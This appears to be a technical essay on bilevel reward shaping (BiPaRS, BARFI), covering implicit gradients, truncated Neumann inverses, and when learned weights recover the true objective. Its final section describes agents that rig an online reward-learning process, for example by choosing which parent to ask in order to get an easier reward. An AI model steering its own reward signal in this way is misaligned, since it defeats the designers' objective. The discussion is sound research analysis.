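Only φ_3 is a weight on the designer's auxiliary reward. The outer level learns φ_1 from scratch, so the method does more than weight existing rewards. If φ_2 and φ_3 were zero, the policy would train entirely on a learned reward, much as in the system of Zheng and colleagues. Bahrpeyma describes the step from BiPaRS to BARFI as a generalisation from shaping weights to the reward function itself. When BARFI recovers from a bad auxiliary reward, the recovery may therefore be due to φ_1 as much as to the weights.

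Gupta and colleagues ran a simpler version of the formula. In three of their four environments, all three terms are linear functions of state features, so φ_1 does not depend on the action. In the fourth, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the blend is φ_1 + r_p + φ_3 r_aux, where φ_1 and φ_3 are single numbers that start at 0 and 1 and are the same in every state.

### The gradient at a trained policy

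Let Δ(θ, φ) be the update that the inner level makes to the policy, including the effect of any penalty on θ. Once training has converged, Δ is zero. If φ changes slightly and training converges again, the policy settles at a new θ where Δ is zero again. Δ therefore stays at zero as φ varies, and so its total derivative with respect to φ is zero too:

A + H · dθ/dφ = 0, where A = ∂Δ/∂φ and H = ∂Δ/∂θ

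A is the change in the update when the reward changes and the policy stays put. H is the change in the update when the policy moves and the reward stays put; if Δ is the gradient of an inner objective, H is that objective's Hessian. Solving for the policy sensitivity gives

dθ/dφ = (−H)⁻¹ A

and the chain rule gives the outer gradient

dJ/dφ = g · (−H)⁻¹ A

where g is the policy gradient on the primary reward at the trained policy.

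A also appears in BiPaRS, where its product with the step size is the one-step estimate of the sensitivity. The inverse converts this one-step change into the total change the policy would eventually make. A change in the reward pushes the policy away from the point where it had converged until the curvature of the inner objective balances the push, so the policy moves furthest in the directions where curvature is weakest.

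The formula requires a twice-differentiable inner objective and an invertible H. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, add that the method only works for hyperparameters that change the training objective. A learning rate changes how training proceeds but not the points it can converge to, so the method cannot tune it. Likewise, an auxiliary reward that speeds up learning without moving the end point has an implicit gradient of zero, even though speed is the main reason for adding auxiliary rewards.

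### The two-action example with a penalty

In the example of two actions, where A earns the primary reward of 1 and B the misleading auxiliary reward of 2, the inner gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − 2z). Unless z = ½, it is zero only when p is 0 or 1, which a sigmoid reaches only at infinite θ. With z = 1, training pushes θ towards minus infinity ever more slowly, without reaching a stationary point. The slope of the primary return, p(1 − p), also approaches zero. At exactly z = ½, the inner gradient is zero for every policy, but H is also zero and has no inverse.

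An L2 penalty fixes this by pulling θ towards zero. With a coefficient of 0.5, the inner level subtracts 0.25θ² from its objective and hence 0.5θ from its gradient. At z = 1 the fixed point satisfies

−p(1 − p) − 0.5θ = 0

which gives θ ≈ −0.473 and p ≈ 0.384. The remaining pieces follow:

- A = −2p(1 − p) ≈ −0.473
- H = −p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) − 0.5 ≈ −0.555
- dθ/dz ≈ −0.473 / 0.555 ≈ −0.85
- dJ/dz ≈ 0.236 × (−0.85) ≈ −0.20

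A one-step estimate at the same policy, with a step size of 1, would be −0.11. Both have the right sign, and the implicit gradient is 1.8 times as large because it also includes the effect of later updates.

With the penalty, the policy chooses A only 62% of the time at z = 0, where the agent ignores the misleading reward, and 75% of the time at z = −1. The outer level therefore still pushes the weight below zero, now partly to offset the penalty. In BARFI, it could also offset the penalty by raising φ_2. The size of a learned weight thus depends on the penalty as well as on the quality of the hint.

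Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, found the same dependence in a problem with an exact solution. They learned a reward for training a model to reproduce data, and the inner level added a bonus of strength λ for randomness. For data with Gaussian noise, the best reward penalises squared errors by λ/2 times the inverse of the noise covariance, so doubling λ doubles the best reward.

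### Avoiding the inverse

A policy with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries, and inverting it directly would take on the order of a trillion operations, so BARFI never builds it. Computing the outer gradient means multiplying g by the inverse Hessian and then by A. If this is done from left to right, every intermediate result is a vector.

The product of the Hessian and a list v comes from differentiating twice. With f as the inner objective,

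H v = ∇_θ ( ∇_θ f · v )

The program computes the ordinary gradient of f, takes its dot product with v, and then differentiates that number while holding v constant. Differentiating the same kind of dot product with respect to φ gives the product with A.

That leaves the inverse. At a maximum the inner objective curves downwards, so M = −H has no negative eigenvalues, and a penalty can make them all strictly positive. (An eigenvalue of M is the curvature in one particular direction.) The Neumann series then expresses the inverse through multiplications alone:

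M⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηM) + (I − ηM)² + … ]

This series is the matrix form of the geometric series for 1/x. Its terms shrink if η times the largest curvature is below 2, and Gupta and colleagues suggest setting η to 1 divided by the largest curvature. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) warns that η needs careful choice and that the series can be numerically unstable. The program starts with u = g, repeatedly replaces u with u − ηMu, adds up all the versions of u, and multiplies the total by η.

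In the two-action example, M is the scalar 0.555. With η = 1, the terms are 1, 0.445, 0.198 and so on. The first six add up to 1.79. The exact inverse is 1.80, so the outer gradient is accurate to within 1%.

The published pseudocode differs from this in two signs. It uses the series for H instead of −H, and it omits the minus sign that belongs in front of H⁻¹. At a maximum the eigenvalues of H are negative, so the terms of that series grow and it diverges. With few terms and a small η, however, the two errors nearly cancel, because the sum stays close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix and so has the same sign as (−H)⁻¹. Adding more terms to the series as printed would make the estimate worse.

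### The learned discount factor

With the penalty on the inner level's discount factor, γ_in, the full outer problem is

maximise J(θ(φ, γ_in)) − λ_γ γ_in

The discount factor is a single adjustable number passed through a sigmoid, and it starts at 0.99. Its gradient has the same form as before, but with the derivative of Δ with respect to the discount factor in place of A.

The penalty favours prompt feedback. If a goal is 18 steps away and gives a reward of 100, its discounted value at the first step is less than 0.001 with γ_in = 0.5, so a policy that trains on the goal reward alone gets almost no guidance there. A reward of 1 for each step closer to the goal gives guidance immediately. The outer level can lower the discount factor and keep the primary return high only with something like this second reward. In the extreme case, the blended reward equals the optimal action values, and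 the agent can simply pick the action with the highest immediate reward. Long-term consequences are then predicted by the outer level instead of the inner one, and the outer level learns only from the primary return.

This partly makes up for the implicit gradient not accounting for learning speed, though only indirectly. Quick feedback usually makes learning faster, but the objective doesn't include the number of updates the policy needs.

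In theory, the penalty is too weak to do much harm in most of the tests. In GridWorld, the grid with the centre bonus, its coefficient is 4 and reaching the goal is worth 100, so even cutting the discount factor to zero would not make up for losing more than 4% of successes. The penalty could do more harm in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Success there is worth 1 and the coefficient is 0.25, so a lower discount factor could make up for losing nearly a quarter of successes. Gupta and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed in HalfCheetah, but it fell as learning progressed in the other environments.

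### The training loop

With the settings for GridWorld, BARFI runs as follows:

1. The agent collects about 150 episodes and stores them. The blend starts out as naive shaping.
2. It makes 165 policy updates, each on one stored episode drawn at random.
3. It runs the current policy for three new episodes and computes g from their primary reward.
4. It computes A and the products with H from stored episodes, and updates φ and the discount factor.
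5. It adds the three new episodes to the store.
6. It makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, starting from the previous policy, and returns to step 3.

The warm start in step 6 saves a lot of work because a small change in φ should move the fixed point only slightly. Using old episodes saves experience because the inner level collects no data itself, whereas each round of BiPaRS needs a fresh batch for both levels.

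Fifteen updates on one episode each are too few to train the policy to convergence. GridWorld uses RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, the 15 updates move a policy parameter by about 0.015, and in the same round a reward parameter can move by about 0.005. The policy can approach its fixed point only over many rounds, and only if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. HalfCheetah uses Adam, a similar optimiser, and at the reported learning rates a reward parameter can move about twice as far per round as a policy parameter.

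Old data also changes what the fixed point is. The inner update multiplies ψ by the blended return for stored episodes and makes no correction for the fact that an earlier policy chose the actions. Suppose the agent in the two-action example has stored equal numbers of episodes with A and B. Without a penalty, the update is then zero at

p = 1 / (1 + 2z)

At z = 0.25, action A is worth twice as much as B in the blended reward. Training on fresh data would lead the policy to always choose A, but training on the stored data leads it to choose A only two-thirds of the time. This distortion fades as new episodes replace old ones, but the GridWorld store holds 1,000 episodes and adds three per round, so replacing them all takes more than 300 rounds. Gupta and colleagues argue that the learned reward can compensate for this kind of bias.

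This fixed point also has the benefit of being finite without any penalty. This may explain how BARFI could work in MountainCar, where the reported policy penalty is zero. Another possible reason is that a short series always returns a finite answer, even when the Hessian has no inverse.

### Unrolling the inner updates

Gupta and colleagues built a second version, BARFI unrolled, which differentiates through every inner update. Like the incremental method of Hu and colleagues, it follows the path of training. The policy does not need to converge, because the method measures the effect of the reward on the policy that training actually produced. It can therefore credit a reward for speeding up learning, at least within the updates it covers.

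Unrolling takes a lot of memory because the program has to keep every intermediate set of parameters to work backwards through them. Lorraine and colleagues put the memory at order PI + m for unrolling and P + m for the implicit method, where P is the number of policy parameters, I the number of updates and m the number of reward parameters. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, compared the two methods by training a four-layer image network to adapt to new tasks. Unrolling filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card after about 16 updates, while the memory for their implicit method did not depend on the number of updates. Gupta's group measured the same growth in memory and computation in HalfCheetah, and they do not recommend the unrolled version.

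If the policy has already converged, differentiating through k plain gradient steps gives exactly the first k terms of the Neumann series, with η as the step size. Lorraine and colleagues proved this, and *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) sets out the derivation. As k grows, the sum approaches the exact inverse. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) also shows this, assuming that each step brings the policy closer to its fixed point.

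The unrolled and implicit versions differ when the policy has not converged. Unrolling uses derivatives from throughout training, including the misleading early ones described by Mehmood and colleagues. In their least-squares experiments, a step size below the best one slowed convergence but reduced the resulting error in the sensitivity. The implicit version uses derivatives only from the last policy, as if training had ended there.

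### How accurate is the truncated inverse?

BARFI's reported settings for GridWorld, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and HalfCheetah are η = 0.0005 and n = 5. The sum runs from 0 to n, so it has six terms. Gupta and colleagues do not report how close this sum comes to the true inverse, but in a direction with curvature h, the correctly signed series gives (1 − (1 − ηh)⁶)/h, and the exact answer is 1/h.

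| Curvature h | Exact inverse | Six terms, η = 0.0005 | Share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0030 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0030 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0026 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 98% |

As curvature rises from 1 to 100, the exact inverse falls by a factor of 100, but the truncated one falls by only 12%. Unless curvature is in the hundreds, the truncated inverse is therefore close to 0.003 times the identity matrix, and multiplying by it does little except rescale. Replacing the inverse with the identity matrix is equivalent to differentiating through a single update. So at these lower curvatures, BARFI's outer gradient is the one-step meta-gradient of Hu and colleagues, computed at a policy that has had 15 updates since the reward last changed.

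Curvature in the hundreds is plausible in GridWorld, where rewards of 50 and 100 add up over many steps and multiply the second derivatives. By the rule that η should be 1 over the largest curvature, 0.0005 would suit a maximum of 2,000. The truncated series is accurate in that steepest direction but still inaccurate in flat ones. In a direction where the GridWorld policy penalty provides the only curvature, 0.25, the exact inverse is 4 but the truncated one is still 0.003, and it would take about 5,500 terms to reach half the exact value.

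*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a bound that supports the same conclusion. When a program differentiates through only the last K steps, the bound on the error in the outer gradient is proportional to (1 − ημ)^K, where μ is the smallest curvature. With η = 0.0005, μ = 0.25 and K = 6, this factor is 0.999, so differentiating through six steps barely tightens the bound.

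The overall scale matters little for the weights, because RMSprop and Adam largely undo it. The loss of relative size between directions is more serious. Suppose that raising a weight pushes the policy in two directions at once. The first has curvature 10, and the push raises the primary return at a rate of 1. The second has curvature 0.5, and the push lowers the return at a rate of 0.2. The exact outer gradient is 1/10 − 0.2/0.5 = −0.3, so the weight should fall. The truncated gradient is about 0.003 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.0024, so the weight rises instead, which is another case of short-horizon bias.

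The scale also matters wherever the outer level combines the return with a penalty. In a direction of curvature 1, truncation shrinks the return's contribution to the outer gradient by a factor of about 330. If the penalty on the discount factor enters the same update at its stated size, its coefficient of 4 in GridWorld acts like one of about 1,300. Reaching the goal is worth only 100, so the return would no longer safely outweigh the penalty as it does in the written objective. The falling discount factors are therefore weak evidence that the learned rewards had become more informative, since they might have fallen anyway.

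Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of inner updates need not reach the optimum. Citing Rajeswaran and colleagues, they argue that the effect of this approximation error is bounded if the policy comes within a small distance ε of the optimum. That is reasonable when the policy does get that close. But after a single update in the two-action example, θ is at −0.25, barely halfway to the fixed point, and the implicit formula with the exact inverse gives −0.23 instead of −0.20.

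But the theorem of Rajeswaran and colleagues guarantees an accurate gradient only if two tolerances are small, one for the trained parameters and one for the product with the inverse. It also assumes that the inner objective has a guaranteed minimum curvature in every direction. The argument about ε covers only the first tolerance. In their synthetic test, two iterations of the solver for the inverse left an error that further inner training did not remove, and five iterations removed it. Their solver was conjugate gradient, which computes its own step lengths and so has no η to set. Its five iterations are therefore not comparable to five iterations of the Neumann series with a very small η.

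A crude approximation to the inverse can still be useful. Lorraine and colleagues trained a network to alter training images to help a classifier generalise, and compared several approximations. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.6% with three Neumann terms and 94.7% with three unrolled steps. The identity matrix gave 94.1%, three-quarters of the gain from the Neumann terms. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that a truncated gradient still points in an improving direction under reasonable assumptions, but that those assumptions are infeasible to check.

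So BARFI may well learn good rewards with these settings, but it is much less clear that implicit differentiation is the reason. The method also has a free reward term, a learned discount, a store of old episodes and 15 policy updates per change in the reward, and any of these could explain an advantage over naive shaping. In the GridWorld sensitivity tests, which varied η and n, η = 0.0005 or 0.001 with n = 5 usually worked. These tests cannot distinguish between the explanations, because they did not compare the estimated gradient with an exact one.

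### Better approximations of the curvature

The evidence is mixed on conjugate gradient, the obvious replacement for the Neumann series. Lorraine and colleagues found it unstable in the image experiment and no better than the identity. On a small linear problem, where they could compute the exact answer, it came closer to the true gradient in distance, but the Neumann series often matched the gradient's direction better. *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that the error from an iterative solver makes the implicit method less stable than simpler methods that differentiate through few updates or none.

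Other work replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* approximates the curvature using the structure of the network, as a compromise between accuracy and computation. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a property of policies trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Their method learns rewards from expert demonstrations, but its inner level has the same form. If the policy has reached its exact optimum and the network can represent that optimum, then −H equals the strength of the bonus times the Fisher information matrix, which is the discounted sum of the products ψψᵀ along the policy's own episodes and needs only first derivatives.

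Suppose the two-action example uses an entropy bonus of strength 0.5 instead of the L2 penalty. Then θ = (1 − 2z)/0.5, which is −2 at z = 1. The Fisher matrix is p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in A, so the sensitivity is −2/0.5 = −4. Differentiating θ directly gives the same value.

Sevriukov and colleagues add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal to keep it invertible and store a compressed version of the matrix. On CartPole and a linear control problem, their policies were competitive with those of a method that takes one policy step per reward update. Gupta and colleagues list an entropy bonus as an alternative to their L2 penalty, so BARFI could adopt the same shortcut. But it would have to train the inner policy much closer to convergence than 15 updates allow, because the two matrices are equal only at the optimum.

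## When the learned weights recover the true objective

Even with an exact outer gradient, it would be unclear what the learned weights lead to. "Recovering the true objective" can mean that the trained policy is optimal for the primary reward, that the weights settle at a correct value (such as zero for a harmful reward), or only that the agent learns the task faster than it would without the auxiliary reward.

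A policy can be optimal for the primary reward even when the weight on an auxiliary reward is far from zero. With a weight of −5 on the centre bonus, for example, the best policy in the grid still takes a shortest path to the goal by going around the centre, but the bonus no longer helps the agent find its way.

### Faster learning comes from the learner's limits

A perfect learner would need no auxiliary reward, so auxiliary rewards can help only by making up for the learner's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, develop this idea by separating the designer's reward from the internal reward that the agent maximises. They conjecture that internal rewards can help less as the designer can choose from a wider range of agents, and cannot help at all once that range includes agents without limitations.

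In their first experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied one limit on the agent, the number of steps it could plan ahead. The agent is a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. If the worm is beyond the bird's planning horizon, a reward for eating gives it no reason to choose one move over another. The internal reward therefore added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently, which made it search systematically. The two coefficients were optimised separately for each planning depth.

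When the bird planned eight or more steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no internal reward beat the reward for eating. At depth zero the bird moves at random, so the reward makes no difference. The bonus helped at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, about 1/700 the rate of a bird moving at random. The best internal reward raised the rate to 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that remembered where it had already looked. This internal reward had a coefficient of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions. More training would not let the bird see the worm from farther away, so phasing out the bonus would probably undo the gain.

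Zheng and colleagues note that limits can also come from missing data. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the inner level trains a policy on a shaped reward in one set of environments, while the outer level uses a validation score. A policy that is perfect in the training environments may still fail elsewhere, so even with unlimited computation, the original reward would not be the best one to train on.

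The best weights therefore depend on the learner as well as on the auxiliary reward. Weights that suit an agent that explores poorly may be useless or harmful for one that explores better.

### Many weights produce the same behaviour

A short calculation shows how little an optimal policy reveals about the weights. Take a 5-by-5 grid with no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99. The centre is four moves from the goal, so for an agent in the centre, going straight there is worth 100 × 0.99³ ≈ 97.0. Re-entering the centre takes two moves and pays 50z, where z is the weight on the bonus. Doing this forever is worth

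50z (0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + …) = 50z × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 2,487z

Going to the goal is therefore optimal only for weights below about 0.039. Looping a few times before leaving gives a weighted average of the two values, so it never exceeds the larger one. Naive shaping uses a weight of 1, about 26 times the threshold.

A different discount factor would not make naive shaping safe here. For discount factor γ, the threshold is 2γ²(1 − γ²), which never exceeds 0.5. BARFI could therefore raise the threshold by learning a different discount factor, but the weight would still have to fall.

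Below the threshold, the weight hardly matters for the primary return. With a weight of 0.03 the agent passes through the centre, and with −5 it goes around, but both policies take eight moves from the start to the goal. A positive weight and a large negative one can therefore both be optimal for the same bonus, so in this grid even the sign of a learned weight is an unreliable guide to the bonus's quality. This counts against Hu and colleagues' suggestion that learned weights indicate the quality of the designed rewards.

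In reinforcement learning generally, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding potential-based shaping. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) give the example of a state in which two actions lead to the same next state. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 are equivalent to rewards of 0.5 and 0.

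That paper also explains that this redundancy can waste computation, because noise in the gradient estimates pushes a search over rewards back and forth along directions that don't affect behaviour. BARFI's outer level could drift in the same way if its free reward term covers every state-action pair. The paper's remedy is to pick one representative of each group of equivalent rewards, for instance by fixing one of the two rewards at zero. A designer who wants to interpret learned weights would need a similar rule.

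Some tasks need more precise weights than others. In two further worm-hunting environments, Sorg and colleagues rounded the optimised coefficients to 0.25, −1 and 0.05. The bird then ate 0.0896 and 0.0801 worms per step, almost the same as the 0.0895 and 0.0806 with coefficients tuned to each environment. But in the earlier experiment with hunger and thirst, only a narrow range of penalties worked.

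### The weights must be able to switch the reward off

If zero is among the allowed weights, the outer level has a fallback. Let φ_0 be the parameters that set every auxiliary weight to zero and leave the primary reward unchanged. Then

max over φ of J(θ(φ)) ≥ J(θ(φ_0))

Training with the best weights does at least as well as training on the primary reward alone, whatever the learning algorithm. If training on the primary reward alone finds an optimal policy, so does training with the best weights.

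The fallback guarantees little when the designer most needs the auxiliary reward. On a large grid where an agent trained on the primary reward alone never reaches the goal, the right-hand side is zero and any weights satisfy the inequality. The inequality also describes the best weights that exist, which gradient ascent may not find.

Some constraints on the weights rule out the fallback of setting them all to zero. If the weights must sum to one, a single auxiliary reward always has a weight of 1, and with two harmful rewards, lowering one weight raises the other. In the grid, a minimum weight of 0.05 would make looping optimal for every allowed weight. BiPaRS and BARFI both allow weights of zero.

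### What the weights can express

Turning off the whole auxiliary reward also loses its useful parts. To keep those, the weights must vary at least as finely as the quality of the reward. Even one weight per state can be too coarse, because it multiplies the reward for every action in that state by the same number. Suppose that in some state the auxiliary reward gives +1 to a good action, +1 to a bad one and nothing to a third. No weight for that state can keep the bonus for the good action and remove it from the bad one.

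A weight per state-action pair can do this. Wherever the auxiliary reward is not zero, it can turn the weighted reward into any target reward R:

z(s, a) = (R(s, a) − r_p(s, a)) / r_aux(s, a)

In the 5-by-5 grid, however, the centre bonus applies to only four of the 96 state-action pairs outside the goal, so the weights do not directly affect the other 92.

A constant auxiliary reward of 1 contains no information about the task, but the weights could still set the added reward for each of the 96 state-action pairs. BiPaRS would then be learning a reward from scratch. So when a separate weight for each state-action pair produces a good policy, the auxiliary reward may have contributed little information.

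Control over every pair isn't always necessary. In the standard cart-pole test of Hu and colleagues, the auxiliary reward is 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans and zero for pushing it the other way. Because there are only two actions, changing the reward for one is enough to favour either.

The weight on a small auxiliary reward is harder to learn. To add the same amount of reward, the weight must be ten times as large where r_aux is 0.1 as where r_aux is 1. The gradient for the weight is also proportional to r_aux, so each plain gradient step moves the weight a tenth as far. The added reward therefore changes 100 times more slowly, although optimisers such as Adam reduce the difference.

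### The outer objective needs a slope

Even when suitable weights exist, the gradient may not lead to them. If the inner level always finds the best policy, the primary return in the grid is a step function of the weight. From the start, eight moves from the goal, the return is 100 × 0.99⁷ ≈ 93 for every weight below 0.039 and zero for every weight above. The slope is zero on both sides of the step, so at a weight of 1 the exact outer gradient is zero and does not lower the weight.

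Gupta and colleagues show the same effect in a choice between three actions, with stored data mostly from one of them. They held one action's reward at zero and varied the other two. Small changes in these rewards either left the trained policy's performance unchanged or changed it abruptly. Adding an L2 penalty on the policy parameters made performance vary more smoothly with the rewards.

An entropy bonus also smooths the steps. In the two-action example, where A is the correct action and B has a misleading bonus of 2z, a bonus of strength λ gives

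probability of A = sigmoid((1 − 2z)/λ)

This probability is also the primary return. The table shows how λ affects the slope at the bad initial weight of 1 and the policy at a weight of 0.

| Strength λ | Slope of the primary return at z = 1 | Probability of A at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.00000008 | over 99.999% |
| 0.1 | −0.0009 | 99.995% |
| 0.2 | −0.07 | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 88% |
| 2 | −0.24 | 62% |

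A bonus strength of 0.2 is a reasonable compromise. A weaker bonus leaves almost no slope to follow, while a stronger one makes the agent often choose the wrong action even when it ignores the misleading reward. As with the L2 penalty, lowering the weight further can offset this bias. At λ = 0.5, a weight of about −0.65 brings the probability of A to 99%.

No such compromise exists in the grid, because an entropy bonus strong enough to create a usable slope would overwhelm the task. An agent choosing evenly among four moves earns a bonus of about 1.39λ per step, or about 139λ over an endless discounted future. Once λ exceeds about 0.7, wandering is therefore worth more than the 97 for going from the centre to the goal. But at a weight of 1, looping is worth about 2,400 more than finishing, so even with λ = 0.7 the agent almost never finishes and the slope is still practically zero.

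One answer is to reduce the bonus during training. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* to approach a solution of the original problem, and they found that a fixed bonus generally leads to a worse solution. In the two-action example, this schedule works if the weight falls below ½ while the slope is still large enough to follow. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, where the outer gradient is zero, but in the grid's original problem every weight above 0.039 is already such a point.

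Incomplete training of the inner policy is a more practical source of a nonzero outer gradient, and the one-step estimate of Hu and colleagues relies on it. Training the policy closer to its optimum can therefore make the outer gradient less useful, even though it brings the method closer to the bilevel problem as stated.

### Ties between policies

The outer objective is ambiguous if several policies are equally good for the weighted reward but earn different primary returns. At the grid's exact threshold, for example, looping and finishing tie, and the primary return depends on which one the learner picks. An isolated tie like this matters little, because a slightly lower weight makes finishing the better policy. Ties at a weight of zero are harmless, because all the tied policies earn the same primary return.

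In a worse case, all three terms of BARFI's blend are zero, and every policy is optimal for the blended reward. If a formulation assumed that the agent picks whichever tied policy is best for the true objective, it would count this reward as a perfect solution, although no agent could learn the task from it. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating the policy that their learning algorithm produces.

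Zeng and colleagues use the entropy bonus to choose among optimal policies. They prove that the best policy with the bonus is unique. As the bonus shrinks to zero, that policy approaches the most random of the policies that are optimal without it. For a blank reward, this limit is the uniformly random policy, so the blank reward correctly gets a poor score. The proof assumes that an episode can start in any state, which is not true of the grid.

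This rule makes the problem well defined, but it doesn't favour the policy with the higher primary return. When A and B tie in the two-action example, it selects each of them half the time.

### Can the reward correct a biased learner?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a learned reward can correct faults in the learning algorithm as well as in the auxiliary reward. Their first example is a common shortcut in policy-gradient methods. With ψ_t as before and G_t for the discounted return from step t onwards, the correct gradient for a discounted task averages

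Σ_t γ^t ψ_t G_t

Many algorithms omit the factor γ^t because they tend to need fewer samples without it. The resulting update is not the gradient of any objective and can lead to a suboptimal policy.

Property 2 of the BARFI paper shows that a suitable reward can restore the missing factor. The proof sets the inner discount factor to zero, so that each update uses only the immediate reward, and chooses

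r_φ(s, a) = q(s, a) · d_γ(s, a) / d(s, a)

Here q is the action value in primary reward under the current policy, d is the expected number of visits to the state-action pair in an episode, and d_γ is the same count with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the agent always reaches a state at step 50, the ratio d_γ/d is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The reward at that state is then 0.61 times the action value, as the correct gradient requires.

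Property 3 does the same for experience that an older policy collected. The visits in d are then the older policy's, so the reward also corrects for how often each policy chooses each action.

These properties apply to a single update. Both q and the visit counts depend on the current policy, so the required reward changes whenever the policy does. The properties establish that every policy has a reward that corrects its next update, but not that one reward corrects the whole of training.

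An example with stored data shows the difference. Suppose A has a primary reward of 1 and B has one of 0.5, and the data contain equal numbers of each. For a policy that chooses A with probability p, the reward in Property 3 is 2p for A and 1 − p for B. At p = 0.5, these rewards are 1 and 0.5. If they then stay fixed, training on the stored data stops at p = 2/3, although always choosing A would be best.

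Recomputing the reward there and training again brings p to 4/5, then 8/9, then 16/17. Here the policy approaches the right answer only because the reward keeps changing, but a fixed reward can also work. For instance, setting B's reward to zero makes every update favour A. BARFI might find such a reward, but the proof uses a different one.

Computing the reward in the proof would also require the current policy's action values. A program with those values and the visit counts could correct the policy update directly. The properties are therefore better evidence of what a flexible reward can represent than of what the outer level will learn. Gupta and colleagues caution that the desired reward must be realisable and identifiable.

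The reward functions in the experiments are less flexible than the proofs require. In GridWorld, the free term and the centre bonus depend only on the state. When the inner discount factor is zero, such a reward cannot favour one action over another, and its expected policy update on fresh data is zero. The construction in Property 2 is therefore impossible in most of the grid. When the discount factor is positive, state rewards can still guide the agent, because its actions determine which states it visits next.

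A reward that changes with the policy can also make training unstable. Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the learner's stability.

### When the agent never observes the primary reward

The outer level can learn only if the policy sometimes succeeds. With BARFI's GridWorld settings, each outer update uses three new episodes. If the policy reaches the goal once in 1,000 episodes, only about one update in 330 includes a success. In all the others, the estimated gradient of the primary return is zero.

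Giving the agent a primary reward of −1 at every step does not solve this problem. With a 100-step time limit, every episode that misses the goal earns −100, so all failures look equally bad.

Without successes, BiPaRS has no useful signal for changing its weights from their starting value of 1, which is equivalent to naive shaping. Errors in its estimates of the primary action values may still change them randomly.

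In BARFI, the penalties on the reward parameters and the discount factor continue to act. If the penalty on the reward parameters passes through RMSprop, the optimiser's rescaling lets even a small penalty move a parameter in steps nearly as large as the learning rate when nothing opposes it. At the GridWorld learning rate, a weight that starts at 1 could shrink towards zero within a few hundred updates. The outer level would then remove the auxiliary reward without any evidence that the reward was harmful, and possibly before it had led the agent to the goal.

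### When the primary reward is wrong

The outer level measures success by the primary reward, so it cannot detect errors in that reward. Better optimisation may even make the result worse by removing auxiliary rewards that represented something the designer cared about.

This could happen with HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, whose standard reward combines forward movement with a small penalty for using the joints. Gupta and colleagues treat movement as the primary reward and the penalty as auxiliary. The outer level may therefore reduce or reverse the penalty if doing so makes the robot run faster. That is correct if the penalty is only a training aid. If the designer also wants to save energy or protect the joints, the penalty belongs in the primary reward.

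Hu and colleagues took one of their auxiliary rewards, a preference for low torque, from research that used it as a safety constraint. In some tasks their method learned to use more torque. They judged this result by the task reward alone, as they had intended, but it would be a failure by the standard of the original constraint.

Further problems arise if the agent can influence what counts as the primary reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it learns, and uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change.

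Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother, because her answer gives it the easier reward. It would ask her even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1. They prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of sacrifice after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

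In a small grid version, each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody uses the average of the two rewards. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and took the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward. An agent using an uninfluenceable process went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

BiPaRS and BARFI avoid this problem when the designer fixes the primary reward before training. The agent's experience influences the auxiliary weights, but each inner update treats them as fixed, so it does not directly reward the policy for steering them. This protection would weaken if the agent maximised its reward over a period that included several weight changes. It would also weaken if people supplied the primary reward through feedback during training, because the agent could then influence that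 feedback. Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that people can modify while it runs to be "almost certainly" riggable.

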